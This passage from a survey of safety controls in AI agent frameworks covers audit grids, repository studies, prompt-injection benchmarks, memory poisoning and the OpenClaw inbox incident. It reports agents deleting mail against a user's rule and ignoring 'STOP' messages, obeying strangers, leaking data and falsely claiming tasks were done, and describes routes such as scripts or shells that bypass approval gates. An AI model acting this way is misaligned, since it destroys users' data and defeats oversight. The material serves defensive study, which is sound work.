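Secret redaction removes passwords and access keys from logs, tool results or the model's context. Gemini CLI masks them in its logs and removes them from the settings it passes to other programs. Redaction usually depends on recognising what a secret looks like, so it can miss one in an unusual format. It also doesn't remove the access a secret gives, so an agent that never sees the mailbox password can still delete mail through a tool that has it. The cloud version of Codex goes further and deletes the secrets it used for setup before the agent starts work.

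A framework that registers extensions keeps an explicit list of the add-ons it has loaded and the operations each one provides. A user can spot an unexpected add-on in this list but can learn little from it about what the add-on's code does. According to Huang, in February 2026 OpenClaw scanned the code of new skills line by line for suspicious patterns, such as a program that reads stored keys and also contacts the network, but did not require a signature showing who had made a plugin. Such scans also miss harmful instructions written in ordinary English, and a skill consists largely of instructions.

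Input filters check for hostile text before it reaches the model, and output filters check what the model produces. They catch known attacks with little overhead, but attackers can rephrase, and Xu and Chen cite work that uses machine learning to search for wording that gets through. An auditor should also be wary of counting other features as filters. Huang lists compaction as a defence against slow manipulation because it drops older messages, but it may also drop the user's own safety instructions.

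Activity logs record what the agent did. They help the user notice a deletion, undo it and find the cause, but they cannot prevent it. Codex can send a record of each approval decision and tool result to an outside monitoring system, but only if the user turns this on. Huang found that OpenClaw did not protect its local logs against tampering, so an intruder could edit the evidence, and that it did not monitor for unusual behaviour. Those findings are from February, and OpenClaw has had many releases since.

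Limits on steps and spending stop an agent that is stuck in a loop or running up a bill, but they don't restrict what each step does. A cap of fifty steps doesn't prevent an agent from deleting ten thousand files with one command.

### A grid for deleting one file

The auditor can now combine the routes and the controls in a grid. Suppose a user of an imaginary framework wants to protect a folder of contracts. They have turned on "ask before deleting" and added a rule that forbids the file tool from accessing the folder. The grid might look like this.

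| Route | Approval | Rule protecting the folder | Sandbox | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File tool | Always asks | Applies | Applies | Records the file's name |
| Shell | Asks only for the standard delete command | Does not apply | Applies, but allows writing in this folder | Records the command |
| Extension | Asks only if the extension labels the operation destructive | Does not apply | Does not apply, because the extension runs as a separate program | Records the request but not what the extension did |
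| Scheduled job | Never asks, because nobody is there to answer | Applies only if the job uses the file tool | Applies only if the job's own settings include it | Same as for the tool it uses |

The agent always asks before deleting on only one of the four routes, although the user believes it will ask every time. To clear space, a model could write a short script that deletes the contracts, and no prompt would appear because the script does not use the standard delete command. This could happen without any harmful intent, since a script is a normal way to handle many files at once.

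The scheduled job is mainly a different way of running the other three tools, so an auditor who has already checked the file tool may overlook it. Each cell should therefore give the setting or line of code that supports it and state whether the control is on by default, available but off by default, or absent. If the auditor can't tell, the entry should be "unknown", and that cell should be among the first to be tested.

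The grids for real frameworks differ from the imaginary one. With Codex's defaults, the agent can delete a file in the working folder through the shell without asking, but deleting something through an extension always needs approval if the extension labels the operation as destructive. This is nearly the reverse of the imaginary case. It makes some sense because sandboxed commands can't alter the version-control folder, so the user can restore any file whose latest version they had saved there. A file they had never saved there would be lost. In OpenClaw's default setup, an approval prompt on the file tool alone would offer little protection, because the agent could still use the shell.

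Adding a prompt to every route would close the gap only until the next new tool was added. Dai and colleagues recommend attaching controls to the thing that needs protection instead of to each interface. For the contracts, this could mean a sandbox that makes the folder read-only for every command and extension, with a single gate through which all approved deletions must pass. Building this would take more work than adding a prompt, particularly for extensions that run as separate programs.

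### Controls and tests in 157 projects

The study by Dai and colleagues is the broadest survey of how often projects have such controls. They searched GitHub for agents and added projects from curated lists. They kept only projects that had at least 100 stars as of May 2026, connected to a language model, included something a user could run, and gave the model at least one way to act. Of the final 157 projects, about 27% automated software engineering, 20% were personal assistants and 19% were coding assistants. The rest did research, operated browsers or served a particular field.

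Reviewers read each project's documentation, code, settings and tests. They recorded where the agent could act, what controls there were, what the tests covered and which combinations looked risky. Every label had to be tied to something in the repository. The reviewers developed the categories as they went along, used language models for some of the finding and summarising of material, and checked the results by hand.

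Of the 157 projects, 148 let the agent run commands. Of those, 137 had approval or authorisation controls, 98 had permission rules and 103 had some form of sandboxing. The reviewers found no sandbox in the other 45. They also found that 155 projects exposed credentials to some risk, and that 36% of those had no system for managing or redacting credentials.

The number of projects that stop and ask a person is probably lower than 137, because the category covers any explicit permission for a powerful action. One of the examples is a program that must present a valid token before it can use an interface. A project also counts if it has an approval gate on one route and none on the others. By the same logic, a sandbox that is off by default, like OpenClaw's, would count as present.

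The testing figures reveal a larger gap.

| Kind of test | Share of the 157 projects |
|---|---|
| Conventional tests of whether the software works | 87.3% |
| Tests aimed at security or safety | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or exercises resembling an attack | 49.7% |
| Tests with prompt injection or other adversarial input | 5.1% |

A security test checks that the agent cannot cross a boundary, whereas a conventional test might check that a function returns the right list of files. The browser agent browser-use, for example, tests that blocked sites stay blocked even when someone adds login text to the address. Only eight projects had adversarial tests, which go further by supplying the kind of input an attacker might write.

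The researchers also found 45 projects where they could trace a path from untrusted text to an action. They report that 97.8% of these projects lacked adversarial tests, which fits 44 of the 45. The count of 45 looks low, because almost any agent that reads web pages or email has such a path. The reviewers seem to have recorded one only where it was obvious from the repository.

Dai and colleagues say they recorded whether a control was present but did not test whether it worked, and they call the risky combinations candidates for review, not confirmed vulnerabilities. They did not measure how often two reviewers independently gave the same label, so readers can't tell how much the counts depend on who did the labeling. The study also misses protections on a company's servers. For the public code, its figures are best read as an upper limit on how many of these projects protect their users.

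One of their recommendations is that each powerful route should have a test that fails if someone removes the route's control. An outsider can easily contribute such a test because it can be small and does not require the maintainers to change any default.

### Should the library or the application provide the guarantee?

Hossain, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Containment Gap*, used a stricter standard. They asked which protections three frameworks provide before anyone configures them. The three were LangChain, AutoGPT and OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents. *The Containment Gap* appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. It tests for six principles:

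- A policy check stands between the model's plan and its execution.
- Each session has a limited set of tools, with limits on how and how long the agent may use them.
- The framework checks anything the agent wants to store in long-term memory.
- Security checks take place at every stage of the loop, not only where input arrives.
- Agents that send each other messages must prove who they are.
- Something watches the run for unusual behaviour and can step in.

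Two raters scored each framework on each principle, and a third person helped settle their differences. The raters' agreement was 0.81, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. No framework met any of the six principles by default. If the developer configured them, LangChain could meet four at least in part, the Agents SDK five, and AutoGPT one. None of the three checked what went into memory.

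Some of these verdicts are too harsh. According to the audit, the Agents SDK failed on memory because it had no built-in memory. That is hardly a flaw in the SDK, although a developer who adds memory still has to protect it. Hossain and colleagues also conclude that frameworks built for more autonomy have weaker protection, but a comparison of three frameworks can only suggest this.

To test what could happen without a memory check, they then built a simulated benefits office on LangChain, in which an agent approved or refused claims under a simple rule. Partway through, they placed a false policy note in the agent's memory telling it to refuse certain applicants from one region. From then on, the agent refused every eligible applicant the note targeted. Two stronger commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o, did the same. In a test with a more complicated rule and Claude Sonnet 4.6,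 the agent refused three-quarters of eligible applicants in the target region. Overall accuracy fell only from 100% to 92.5%, so an office that tracked only that figure could easily miss the problem.

The experiment began with the false note already on its way into memory, so it does not show how easily an attacker could put one there. Hossain and colleagues wrote a short program that rejected suspicious notes, and it blocked the attack completely in most of the tests. But the program looked for phrases typical of such notes, and they acknowledge that different wording could defeat it. They ran the attacks only on LangChain.

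One proposal is for frameworks to refuse any tool that the developer has not declared and to check every action against a policy. *Containment Verification* (2026) makes a more ambitious case for putting safety in the framework. Nobody can yet prove how a language model will behave, but a framework is ordinary software, and methods for proving things about software have long existed. The researchers proved that PocketFlow, a very small framework, will enforce a given rule whatever action the model requests. The guarantee covers only rules about actions and data that the proof describes. For example, it can cover a rule against writing outside a particular folder, but not one against deleting anything the user might need.

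The opposing view is that the maintainers of a general-purpose library can't know what each application needs to protect. A default strict enough for a program that pays benefits will annoy a developer whose program sorts holiday photos, and that developer may turn all the protections off. The person writing the application knows which records are irreplaceable and who may approve a payment. A library also can't control code that the developer writes outside it.

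These arguments are compatible if the library supplies the checkpoint and the application supplies the rules. The library's default then matters, because it applies when the developer supplies no rules. Anthropic's agent library refuses the call in that case, so a developer who wants to allow it has to do so explicitly. *The Containment Gap* would score a protection that needs the developer's rules as "requires configuration", the same score it gives one that is off until someone turns it on. An auditor should distinguish the two. Leaving protections off is harder to justify in finished agents, because there is no application developer between the framework and the user to configure them.

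### Automated audit tools

Some frameworks include auditing tools. OpenClaw has one command that prints where commands will run and another that reports risky settings. Codex has a command that runs any program inside its sandbox, so an auditor can see what the sandbox blocks. These tools are quick and worth running first, but they check a user's settings against what the developers consider safe, so they are unlikely to reveal a route the developers overlooked.

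AgentLens, built by Lv and colleagues, automates much of the route-by-control grid. It reads an agent's source code and maps the functions and how they connect. It marks on this map the controls it finds, along with possible weaknesses identified from public vulnerability reports and a language model's scan. Then it searches for paths by which text from outsiders could reach operations that could do harm. For each path, a language model writes a realistic conversation that might trigger the problem, and AgentLens runs the agent in a test environment. Security experts review the results.

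The researchers tried it on five software development agents, Aider, MetaGPT, goose, Cline and Roo-Code. It produced 70 suspicious paths and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, averaging about 40 minutes per agent. Twelve have received CVE numbers, which identify flaws in a public catalogue. Some of the twelve involve hostile instructions in a project file that lead the model to write unsafe code, and maintainers may disagree about whether that is a flaw in the framework.

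Auditing by reading code alone can overstate the number of flaws. Roughly a third of the paths that looked dangerous in the code did not lead to a confirmed problem. Agent Audit, a tool that reads code without running it, also raised false alarms on Langflow, a program for building AI applications. None of its findings there held up, and some were fake passwords in test files. On the same program, AgentLens found 11 confirmed vulnerabilities, and AgentFuzz, which runs the software, found three.

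How many flaws AgentLens misses is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list for these five agents. As a partial check, the researchers collected 20 known vulnerabilities in one version of OpenClaw. AgentLens found 15 of them, while Claude Opus 4.6, the model it uses, found at most two on its own. The model's training data may have included descriptions of some of these flaws, but its poor results without AgentLens suggest that this did not help much.

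Such a tool could find the weak cells in a grid much faster than an outside researcher could by reading. But AgentLens starts from places where an attacker can supply input and looks for security violations, so it would miss a case where an agent misunderstands "tidy my inbox" and loses a contract. An auditor worried about that kind of loss still has to fill in the grid by hand.

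## Testing whether the safety features hold

To find out whether the controls in an audit grid work, a researcher has to run the framework and try the actions those controls are meant to stop. A single alarming run is hard to interpret because the model, the framework, the task and the settings all affect the result. To persuade maintainers to change the framework, a researcher has to show that it caused the failure. Otherwise the maintainers can reasonably answer that a better model would fix the problem.

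### Separating the framework from the model

The simplest test replaces the model with a short program that always returns the same tool call, such as "delete message 4031". If the user's policy forbids deletion and the message disappears anyway, the framework is at fault. A test like this costs almost nothing to run, should give the same result every time, and can go into the project's test suite.

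It can't show how often a real model would ask to delete the message, or what the model would try after a refusal. Answering those questions requires runs with a live model. The researcher keeps the model, tasks and permissions the same, changes one feature of the framework, repeats the runs, and records both unsafe actions and completed tasks.

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether an approval gate on the mail tool protects the inbox user. The researcher first decides what counts as unsafe, here the permanent loss of a message the user needed. The researcher then prepares a set of test mailboxes and runs "tidy my inbox" 100 times with the gate off and 100 times with it on. Every run uses the same release of the model and a fresh copy of a mailbox. It is best to alternate between gate-on and gate-off runs, because a provider can update a model without notice, and an update between two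 separate batches would spoil the comparison.

The test also needs something to answer the approval prompts, such as a script that approves deletions that fit the request and refuses the rest. Real users are less careful, so the result is an upper limit on what the gate could achieve. The results below are invented for illustration.

| Outcome | Gate off | Gate on |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the job, lost nothing the user needed | 55 | 56 |
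| Finished the job, lost a needed message | 25 | 16 |
| Did not finish, lost nothing the user needed | 15 | 24 |
| Did not finish, lost a needed message | 5 | 4 |

Unsafe runs fell from 30 to 20, but finished jobs also fell, from 80 to 72. The number of jobs done safely hardly changed, so overall the gate mostly replaced unsafe runs with unfinished ones. That may be a good trade when the harm would be permanent, but maintainers will want to know about it. An agent that did nothing would get a perfect score on a test that counted only unsafe actions, so tests should also count finished jobs.

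The script blocked every deletion it should have blocked, so in the 20 runs that were still unsafe, the agent probably deleted messages by a route the gate doesn't cover, such as the shell. The logs of those 20 runs may be more useful to the maintainers than the totals.

### How many runs are enough

The gate appears to reduce unsafe runs by 10 percentage points, but another 200 runs would give a somewhat different figure. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval. For two rates p₁ and p₂, each from n independent runs, it is approximately

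(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

With rates of 0.30 and 0.20 and 100 runs each, the square root is about 0.061 and the interval runs from about −2 to 22 points, so the gate might prevent a fifth of all runs from going wrong or might do nothing. With 400 runs each and the same rates, the interval is about 4 to 16 points, so it is hard to argue that the gate has no effect. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many runs. If the true rates are 30% and 20%, a researcher needs about 290 runs of each version for an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero.

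The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If the researcher used only 20 mailboxes and ran each version five times on each, runs on the same mailbox would tend to end alike, because some mailboxes are harder than others. With a correlation of 0.5 between such runs, the 100 runs of one version would provide about as much information as 33 independent ones. Adding mailboxes is therefore usually better than adding repeats, although a few repeats are needed to see how much the model varies on the same task. Comparing the two versions mailbox by mailbox also helps, because a difficult mailbox is difficult for both.

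Even if the agent loses nothing in 100 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. For an agent that tidies an inbox every day, that would be nearly one bad run a month.

### From AgentDojo to tests with real tools

Few projects run experiments like this themselves. Dai and colleagues found adversarial tests in only eight of 157 repositories. Most of the testing methods come from academic benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks with fixed scoring.

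AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, set the pattern for testing prompt injection. It gives an agent ordinary jobs in simulated email, banking, travel and office-chat accounts, and plants hostile instructions in the data the agent reads. Code then checks the state of the accounts to see whether the agent did the user's job and whether it did the attacker's. The benchmark also runs the jobs without any attack, so the scores show when a defence makes the agent useless. AgentDojo's original 97 jobs and 629 attack cases are now mainly of historical interest, but later benchmarks still score usefulness and safety together. AgentDojo ran models in its own simple loop, so its scores are weak evidence of how well a particular product's gates and sandboxes work.

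*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in conditions closer to real use. Its 356 tasks ran on OpenHands, which gave the model a real shell, file system and browser inside a container, along with local copies of office websites. Language models played colleagues and customers, some of them manipulative. In some tasks the user wanted something harmful, while in others the request was innocent but the agent could cause harm by the way it carried it out.

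The study tested seven models and scored each run in two ways. A program inspected the final state of the files and websites, and GPT-4.1 judged the transcript. The rate of unsafe behaviour, as judged by GPT-4.1, ranged from 49% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 73% for o3-mini. Those models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The study is more useful today for the scoring problems it exposed.

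The first problem is deciding which tasks to count when calculating the unsafe rate. According to the judge, between 35% and 49% of tasks failed before the agent met anything dangerous, often because it could not log in or navigate a website. Vijayvargiya and colleagues excluded these tasks, so Claude Sonnet 4's unsafe rate of 49% means it acted unsafely in about 30% of all tasks. Improving OpenHands's browser could raise that share simply because the agent would get far enough to do harm more often.

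The judge was also unreliable. On a sample of 100 GPT-4o runs, human experts labelled 72% unsafe, while the judge, GPT-4.1, labelled 36%. It tended to miss unsafe actions that the agent had not announced, and it mistook minor tool errors for failed tasks. The program that inspected the final state missed harmful attempts that failed. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that testers should use both methods and treat the reported rates as lower bounds. An outside researcher can do this with little effort by having code check for lost messages and reading a random sample of transcripts by hand.

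OpenAgentSafety tests different models on the same framework, OpenHands, so its results can't show whether OpenHands is safer than another framework. A researcher could use them as a baseline by changing one feature of OpenHands and rerunning the tasks. The 356 tasks provide less independent evidence than 356 separately written ones would, because many are variations that GPT-4o produced from 80 hand-written tasks.

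Benchmarks from 2026 address some of these gaps. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) pairs each safety task for coding agents with a "capability twin" that tests whether the agent can handle the workflow at all, which helps distinguish an agent that avoided harm from one that couldn't do the task. With Codex as the framework, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6-Sol each passed 97.2% of the twins, yet the success rates of attacks on them differed by 39 percentage points. *HarnessSafe* (2026) follows attacks that persist in an agent's stored state and records the stage at which the framework or model stopped each one. This record is more useful to a maintainer than a pass or fail result because it points to the control that worked.

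### The same model in different frameworks

Running the same model in several frameworks gives the most direct evidence that frameworks matter. In *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, Nguyen and Husain (2025) built the same imaginary university help desk in both AutoGen and CrewAI. Each version had seven agents with the same roles and access to the same kinds of student records. They tried 13 attacks with each of five models, for 65 trials per framework. The attacks included attempts to extract internal instructions, reach private network addresses and misuse the database.

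The AutoGen system rejected 34 of the 65 attacks (52%), and the CrewAI system rejected 20 (31%). If the trials are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide, at about 5 to 38 percentage points. The evidence is stronger when each attack is compared across the two systems using the same model. In the published results, every attack that worked on AutoGen also worked on CrewAI, and another 14 worked only on CrewAI. Chance alone would rarely produce a split this one-sided. However, six of the 14 came from a single model, Grok 2, and Nguyen and Husain report no repeat runs.

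The cause of the difference is less clear. In the AutoGen version, an agent had to call a function to hand a request to another agent, which saw the whole conversation. In the CrewAI version, a central agent assigned subtasks and often summarised them. Nguyen and Husain suggest that the explicit handover gave the model another chance to refuse and that the full history made attacks easier to recognise. Both explanations are plausible, but the systems differed in both respects, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Researchers could test the second explanation by keeping AutoGen and replacing the full history with a summary.

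The scoring also makes it hard to say how much safer AutoGen was. A trial counted as rejected if the agents passed the request around in circles, so a confused system could score as safer. One of the 13 "attacks" was a request for legitimate student data, although leaving it out barely changes the gap. The researchers used ordinary requests only to confirm that each system worked, so the study can't show whether AutoGen's extra refusals made it less useful. Anyone choosing a framework today would need newer results, since all five models are old and Microsoft has put AutoGen into maintenance mode.

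Later studies support the finding that the same model can behave very differently in another framework. *HarnessRisk* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and framework and found that attacks on the same model could succeed more than four times as often in one framework as in another. Agents often finished the user's task while doing something unsafe, so a high completion rate did not show that an agent was safe. On every framework tested, attacks succeeded most often during configuration, which fits the earlier concern about agents that can change their own settings.

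*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared models on their own with the same models inside five frameworks for scientific work. One test used PAIR, an automated attack that keeps rewording a harmful request until the model complies. GPT-5.5 complied with 2% of requests on its own and with 38% to 60% inside the frameworks. But in another comparison, one framework lowered compliance by 20 points while two others raised it by 20. These results show that a framework can weaken refusals the model was trained to make, so a developer can't assume a model's published safety scores still apply inside an agent. They don't show how often an agent harms the person it works for, because the experiments concern users who want something harmful.

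A framework's effect also depends on the model. V³AST-Bench found that the choice of framework mattered more for stronger models. With these models, the same task could end in harm under one framework but not another. So a researcher should test a proposed change on at least two models, including a recent strong one. Otherwise the maintainers can't tell whether the change will still help after users upgrade their models.

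Frameworks also affect ordinary performance. *Mingbird* (2026), which presents a framework for small models, cites one experiment in which changing the framework moved the same model's score by up to 28 points and another in which it reversed the ranking of models. If a new framework makes an agent more capable but less safe, a test that measures only capability or only safety will be misleading.

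Comparisons between finished products are harder to interpret. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports more than 1,200 rounds of attacks on OpenClaw and five related products, in which agents often treated an attacker's early probing as routine troubleshooting. That finding is a useful warning to all six developers, but commercial variants can differ in their models, prompts and permissions as well as their code, so a difference in their scores doesn't show which feature caused it.

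### Adding one safeguard to OpenClaw

Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, came closer to changing one thing at a time. They ran OpenClaw with six models on 47 attack scenarios, first unmodified and then with an approval layer they wrote. The layer let known safe commands through, checked the rest for suspicious patterns, and either blocked risky calls or held them for a person to approve.

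| Model | Attacks stopped without the layer | Attacks stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | 68% | 72% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 49% | 66% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 28% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17% | 19% |

In this experiment, the choice of model mattered much more than the safeguard. Across all six models, 156 attacks got through without the layer, and the layer stopped 18 of them, or about 12%. It helped least with the most vulnerable models. One reason is that the layer checked each call separately, so it could miss an attack spread over several harmless-looking steps. This is evidence against only one pattern-matching layer, and a sandbox or a stricter permission policy might do much better.

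Even the modest gains are uncertain, because Shan and colleagues calculated the second column by adding the layer's new blocks to the attacks already stopped without it. The figure could not fall, even if an attack failed the first time and succeeded the second. They did not measure how often the layer would interrupt ordinary work, and they left a trial with real human approvers for later.

The study also reports that OpenClaw stopped only 17% of attempts to escape its "sandbox", which here means a folder in which the agent was supposed to stay. During the runs without the approval layer, the researchers logged commands that reached outside the folder but did not block them. The figure therefore mainly shows how rarely the models stayed inside on their own, in only three scenarios. It does not measure the effectiveness of OpenClaw's optional container sandbox.

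### Bugs in the frameworks themselves

A safety feature can also fail because of an ordinary programming mistake. In *A Characterization Study of Bugs in LLM Agent Workflow Orchestration Frameworks*, Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined 1,577 accepted bug fixes in three libraries and classified 1,026 bugs. LangChain accounted for 521, LlamaIndex for 436 and Haystack for 69. The most common causes were logic errors (38%) and incorrect use of programming interfaces (25%).

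The study has no category for safety, but the symptoms it records give some indication. About 32% of the bugs caused a crash, which users can at least notice. Another 31% left the program running but doing the wrong thing, which includes breaking limits it was supposed to stay within, and 17% produced unexpected output. So in nearly half the cases the software kept running with a wrong result. A further 3% of bugs came from poor error handling, which includes the kind of mistake that can make a check fail open, as in the airline experiment by Reddy and colleagues.

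These numbers cover only the bugs that developers noticed and fixed. Crashes are easier to notice than silent mistakes, so the true share of silent mistakes is probably higher. All three projects are libraries. The finished agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied don't use such libraries to run their loops, so the results may not apply to a product like Codex CLI.

*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) studies bugs in how both kinds of product handle a model's behaviour, such as a reply in a format the framework can't read. Silent errors were the most common symptom, with 108 cases, 89 of them in Codex and Gemini CLI. Of all the bugs studied in LangChain, 79% caused a crash, compared with 26% in Gemini CLI and 2% in Codex. A finished agent that keeps going after an error is more pleasant to use, but its user may not find out that a step went wrong.

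*Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) gets closest to safety. From 409 fixed bugs in five frameworks, including CrewAI and AutoGen, it identifies three kinds of symptom that earlier studies had not reported. All three can undermine a control:

- The framework ignores a setting the user chose. If the setting was "ask before deleting", the user believes they have a protection that doesn't exist.
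- Steps run in an unexpected order. A deletion might go ahead before the approval that was meant to precede it.
- The record of the run is incomplete or wrong, so a person checking the log afterwards can't tell what the agent did.

A researcher can test for each of these with the scripted stand-in for the model. For the first, the script requests a forbidden deletion and the test checks that the message is still there. For the second, the script requests a deletion and several other actions at once while the approval prompt is pending. For the third, the test compares the log with the contents of the mailbox. The five frameworks had fairly similar patterns of bugs, so a test that finds a bug in one is worth trying on the others.

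### The dispute over *Agents of Chaos*

In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues published *Agents of Chaos*, the best-known test of OpenClaw. They ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks, four on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the agents had access to email and Discord, a group-chat service. Twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave. OpenClaw's founder objected to the test's setup.

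They describe eleven cases in detail. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, revealed private information, wasted computing resources in loops and passed unsafe habits to one another. In several cases an agent said it had finished a task when it had not. In one case, which resembles the inbox example, a researcher who did not own the agent emailed it a secret and later asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting email. After more pressure and two confirmations from the researcher, it reset its local email setup and lost access to its mail, without properly checking that the secret was gone.

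Steinberger replied on OpenClaw's blog that the researchers had run the software with administrator rights, broad shell access, no sandbox and its guardrails disabled. He said they then wrote as if ordinary users got the same setup. He added that sharing an agent with strangers goes against OpenClaw's trust model. According to him, the paper later acknowledged the disabled guardrails, but the headlines did not change.

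The paper's text partly supports his complaint. In the February version, Shapira and colleagues state that the agents had unrestricted shell access, administrator rights in some cases and no limits on their tools. They call these "project-specific choices" but do not compare them with the defaults in that passage. In a later version, they say that the settings differed from the defaults and that they did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations. They describe the result as a "homebrewed" system with many agents and many users. They disclosed the settings from the start, but readers of the first version could easily have missed how unusual those settings were.

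The findings still have value despite this objection. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that certain failures can happen, which takes only one example, and they say they were not trying to estimate how often. An agent that falsely reports success is also a problem when its only user is trusted. Part of the setup also resembles OpenClaw's defaults as of September 2026, which let the agent run shell commands without approval. The most important difference from the defaults is probably that the setup gave strangers access to the agent. On most channels, OpenClaw normally ignores strangers until the owner approves them, which would have blocked many of the attacks before they reached the model.

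Some agents also behaved well. The project's website, Agents of Chaos (2026), lists 16 incidents and describes six in which the agents acted correctly, including one where an agent noticed a pattern of manipulation and warned another. The researchers chose which attacks to try and which incidents to write up, so the ten failures out of 16 can't be used to estimate how often agents fail.

Reporting the results for default and altered settings separately would have prevented much of this argument. A researcher repeating the study could first install OpenClaw, change only what the test requires, and record what happens when a stranger asks the agent to delete an email. They could then repeat the requests after giving strangers access, and again after adding administrator rights. If the harm appears only at the second step, the problem is strangers' access, and a clearer warning on that setting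 may be the remedy. If it also happens when the owner makes the request on a fresh installation, the maintainers have a reason to change the default.

The same rule applies when a test makes a framework look good. Results with OpenClaw's sandbox turned on show what the sandbox can do, but most users will have the default protection. Shan and colleagues tested an approval layer that was not part of OpenClaw, so their results describe a possible addition. Tests of altered settings are still worth running because people loosen their settings, sometimes without understanding the consequences.

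To let others check the comparison, the researcher should publish the configuration file and the exact versions of the framework and the model along with the results. Versions matter because an update can change how the agents work partway through a study. *Agents of Chaos* upgraded OpenClaw on 10 February, during the study, and the upgrade fixed the scheduled tasks that had been failing.

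## Reducing goal misinterpretation

An agent that misreads its user's goal can do harm even when every control works and nobody is attacking it. For example, a user might tell an agent with access to a work folder of 4,000 files to "Clean up old files, but ask me first." "Old" could refer to when someone created, changed or last opened a file. "Clean up" could mean delete or move, and "ask me first" could mean one question at the start or one for every file. The model has to settle these points from the text in its context, which the framework keeps adding to and shortening during the run.

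### How the request changes during a run

A framework with no special protection against goal misinterpretation might combine the user's request with their standing instructions, including one written months ago for a different job: "Be proactive and don't bother me with small things." This conflicts with the request, and the model may treat deleting an old file as a small thing. A log of the chat would show only the request, so an investigator would need the full text that the framework sent to the model to find the conflict.

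Tool descriptions can also lead to misinterpretation. A tool called "clean folder" is described as "removes outdated files", and its code counts any file unchanged for 90 days as outdated. The model picks this tool because the description matches the request, so the tool's developer has in effect decided what "old" means. The log records the call, but the investigator would have to read the tool's code or check the deleted files' dates to discover the 90-day rule.

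The agent's stored memory can also lead it to misread a request. Suppose a user let the agent delete some exported spreadsheets last month, and the agent saved the note "User lets me delete exports." The note omits that the permission was for one occasion, so the agent may later delete other exports without asking. If the log records which notes the framework loaded and when the agent wrote them, an investigator can trace the mistake back to that conversation.

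After the agent has listed a few thousand files, the context is nearly full, and the framework has the model summarise it. The summary reads "Task: delete old files. 1,200 of 4,000 reviewed." It omits the user's words "but ask me first". Anyone can spot the omission by comparing the context before and after summarising, if the framework keeps both.

The main agent then gives the Archive subfolder to a second agent, with the instruction "Delete everything in Archive unchanged for 90 days." The second agent never receives the user's own words, and its instruction is clear, so it has no reason to ask for clarification. The log should link that instruction to the original request so that someone can compare them. There seems to be less evidence about hand-offs than about compaction. Nguyen and Husain's comparison of AutoGen and CrewAI offers weak evidence that summarised hand-offs lose something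 useful, but it could not isolate the cause.

The model ends the run with the message "I cleaned up 1,900 old files." The folder is smaller, and the log looks like a success. A reviewer would find the failure only by checking the log and seeing that the model never asked the user a question before it started deleting files.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had to run to her computer to stop an OpenClaw agent from deleting her email. She had asked it to check the inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts, which Simon Willison reproduced on his blog (Willison, 2026). The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and "during the compaction, it lost my original instruction", she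 wrote.

Her screenshot shows the agent running commands to move old email to the trash in bulk. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the commands continued. She stopped it by killing all the agent's processes on her Mac mini.

Accounts of the damage differ. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox. In Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the agent's message says it trashed or archived hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* states only that the agent reportedly tried to delete her emails.

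Yue's own explanation, compaction, is plausible, but no published log confirms it. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This reply doesn't show that the rule was still in its context, because she had just restated the rule in her question. Conflicting standing instructions may also have contributed. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue told another user she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find but might have missed one. The text that OpenClaw sent to the model just after compaction would show which explanation is right.

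It is also unclear why her messages failed. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, commenters told her that OpenClaw treats a plain "stop" as a built-in command. None of the messages in her screenshot was just that word. If the commenters were right, OpenClaw may have handled her messages as ordinary chat, which the model might read late or not act on. A dependable stop command is part of oversight design, but she would not have needed one here if the agent had kept to the original rule.

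### Rules lost in compaction

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025. The agent had tools to list, read and delete email, and the user told it to suggest deletions but not to delete anything until told. When the context passed 100,000 tokens (word fragments), the researchers compacted it and sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion.

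In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted email without approval in 30 of them. The summary omitted the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted email in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept the rule. The sessions were not fully independent, because they came from 20 random starting points, each tried with five wordings of "continue". But the drop in obedience is large, and the mechanism matches Yue's account.

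Wang and colleagues then repeated the sessions with the same summaries but restated the rule in the user's next message. The agent still deleted email in 13 of 100 sessions. Keeping a rule in the context is therefore necessary but not always sufficient, at least for this model.

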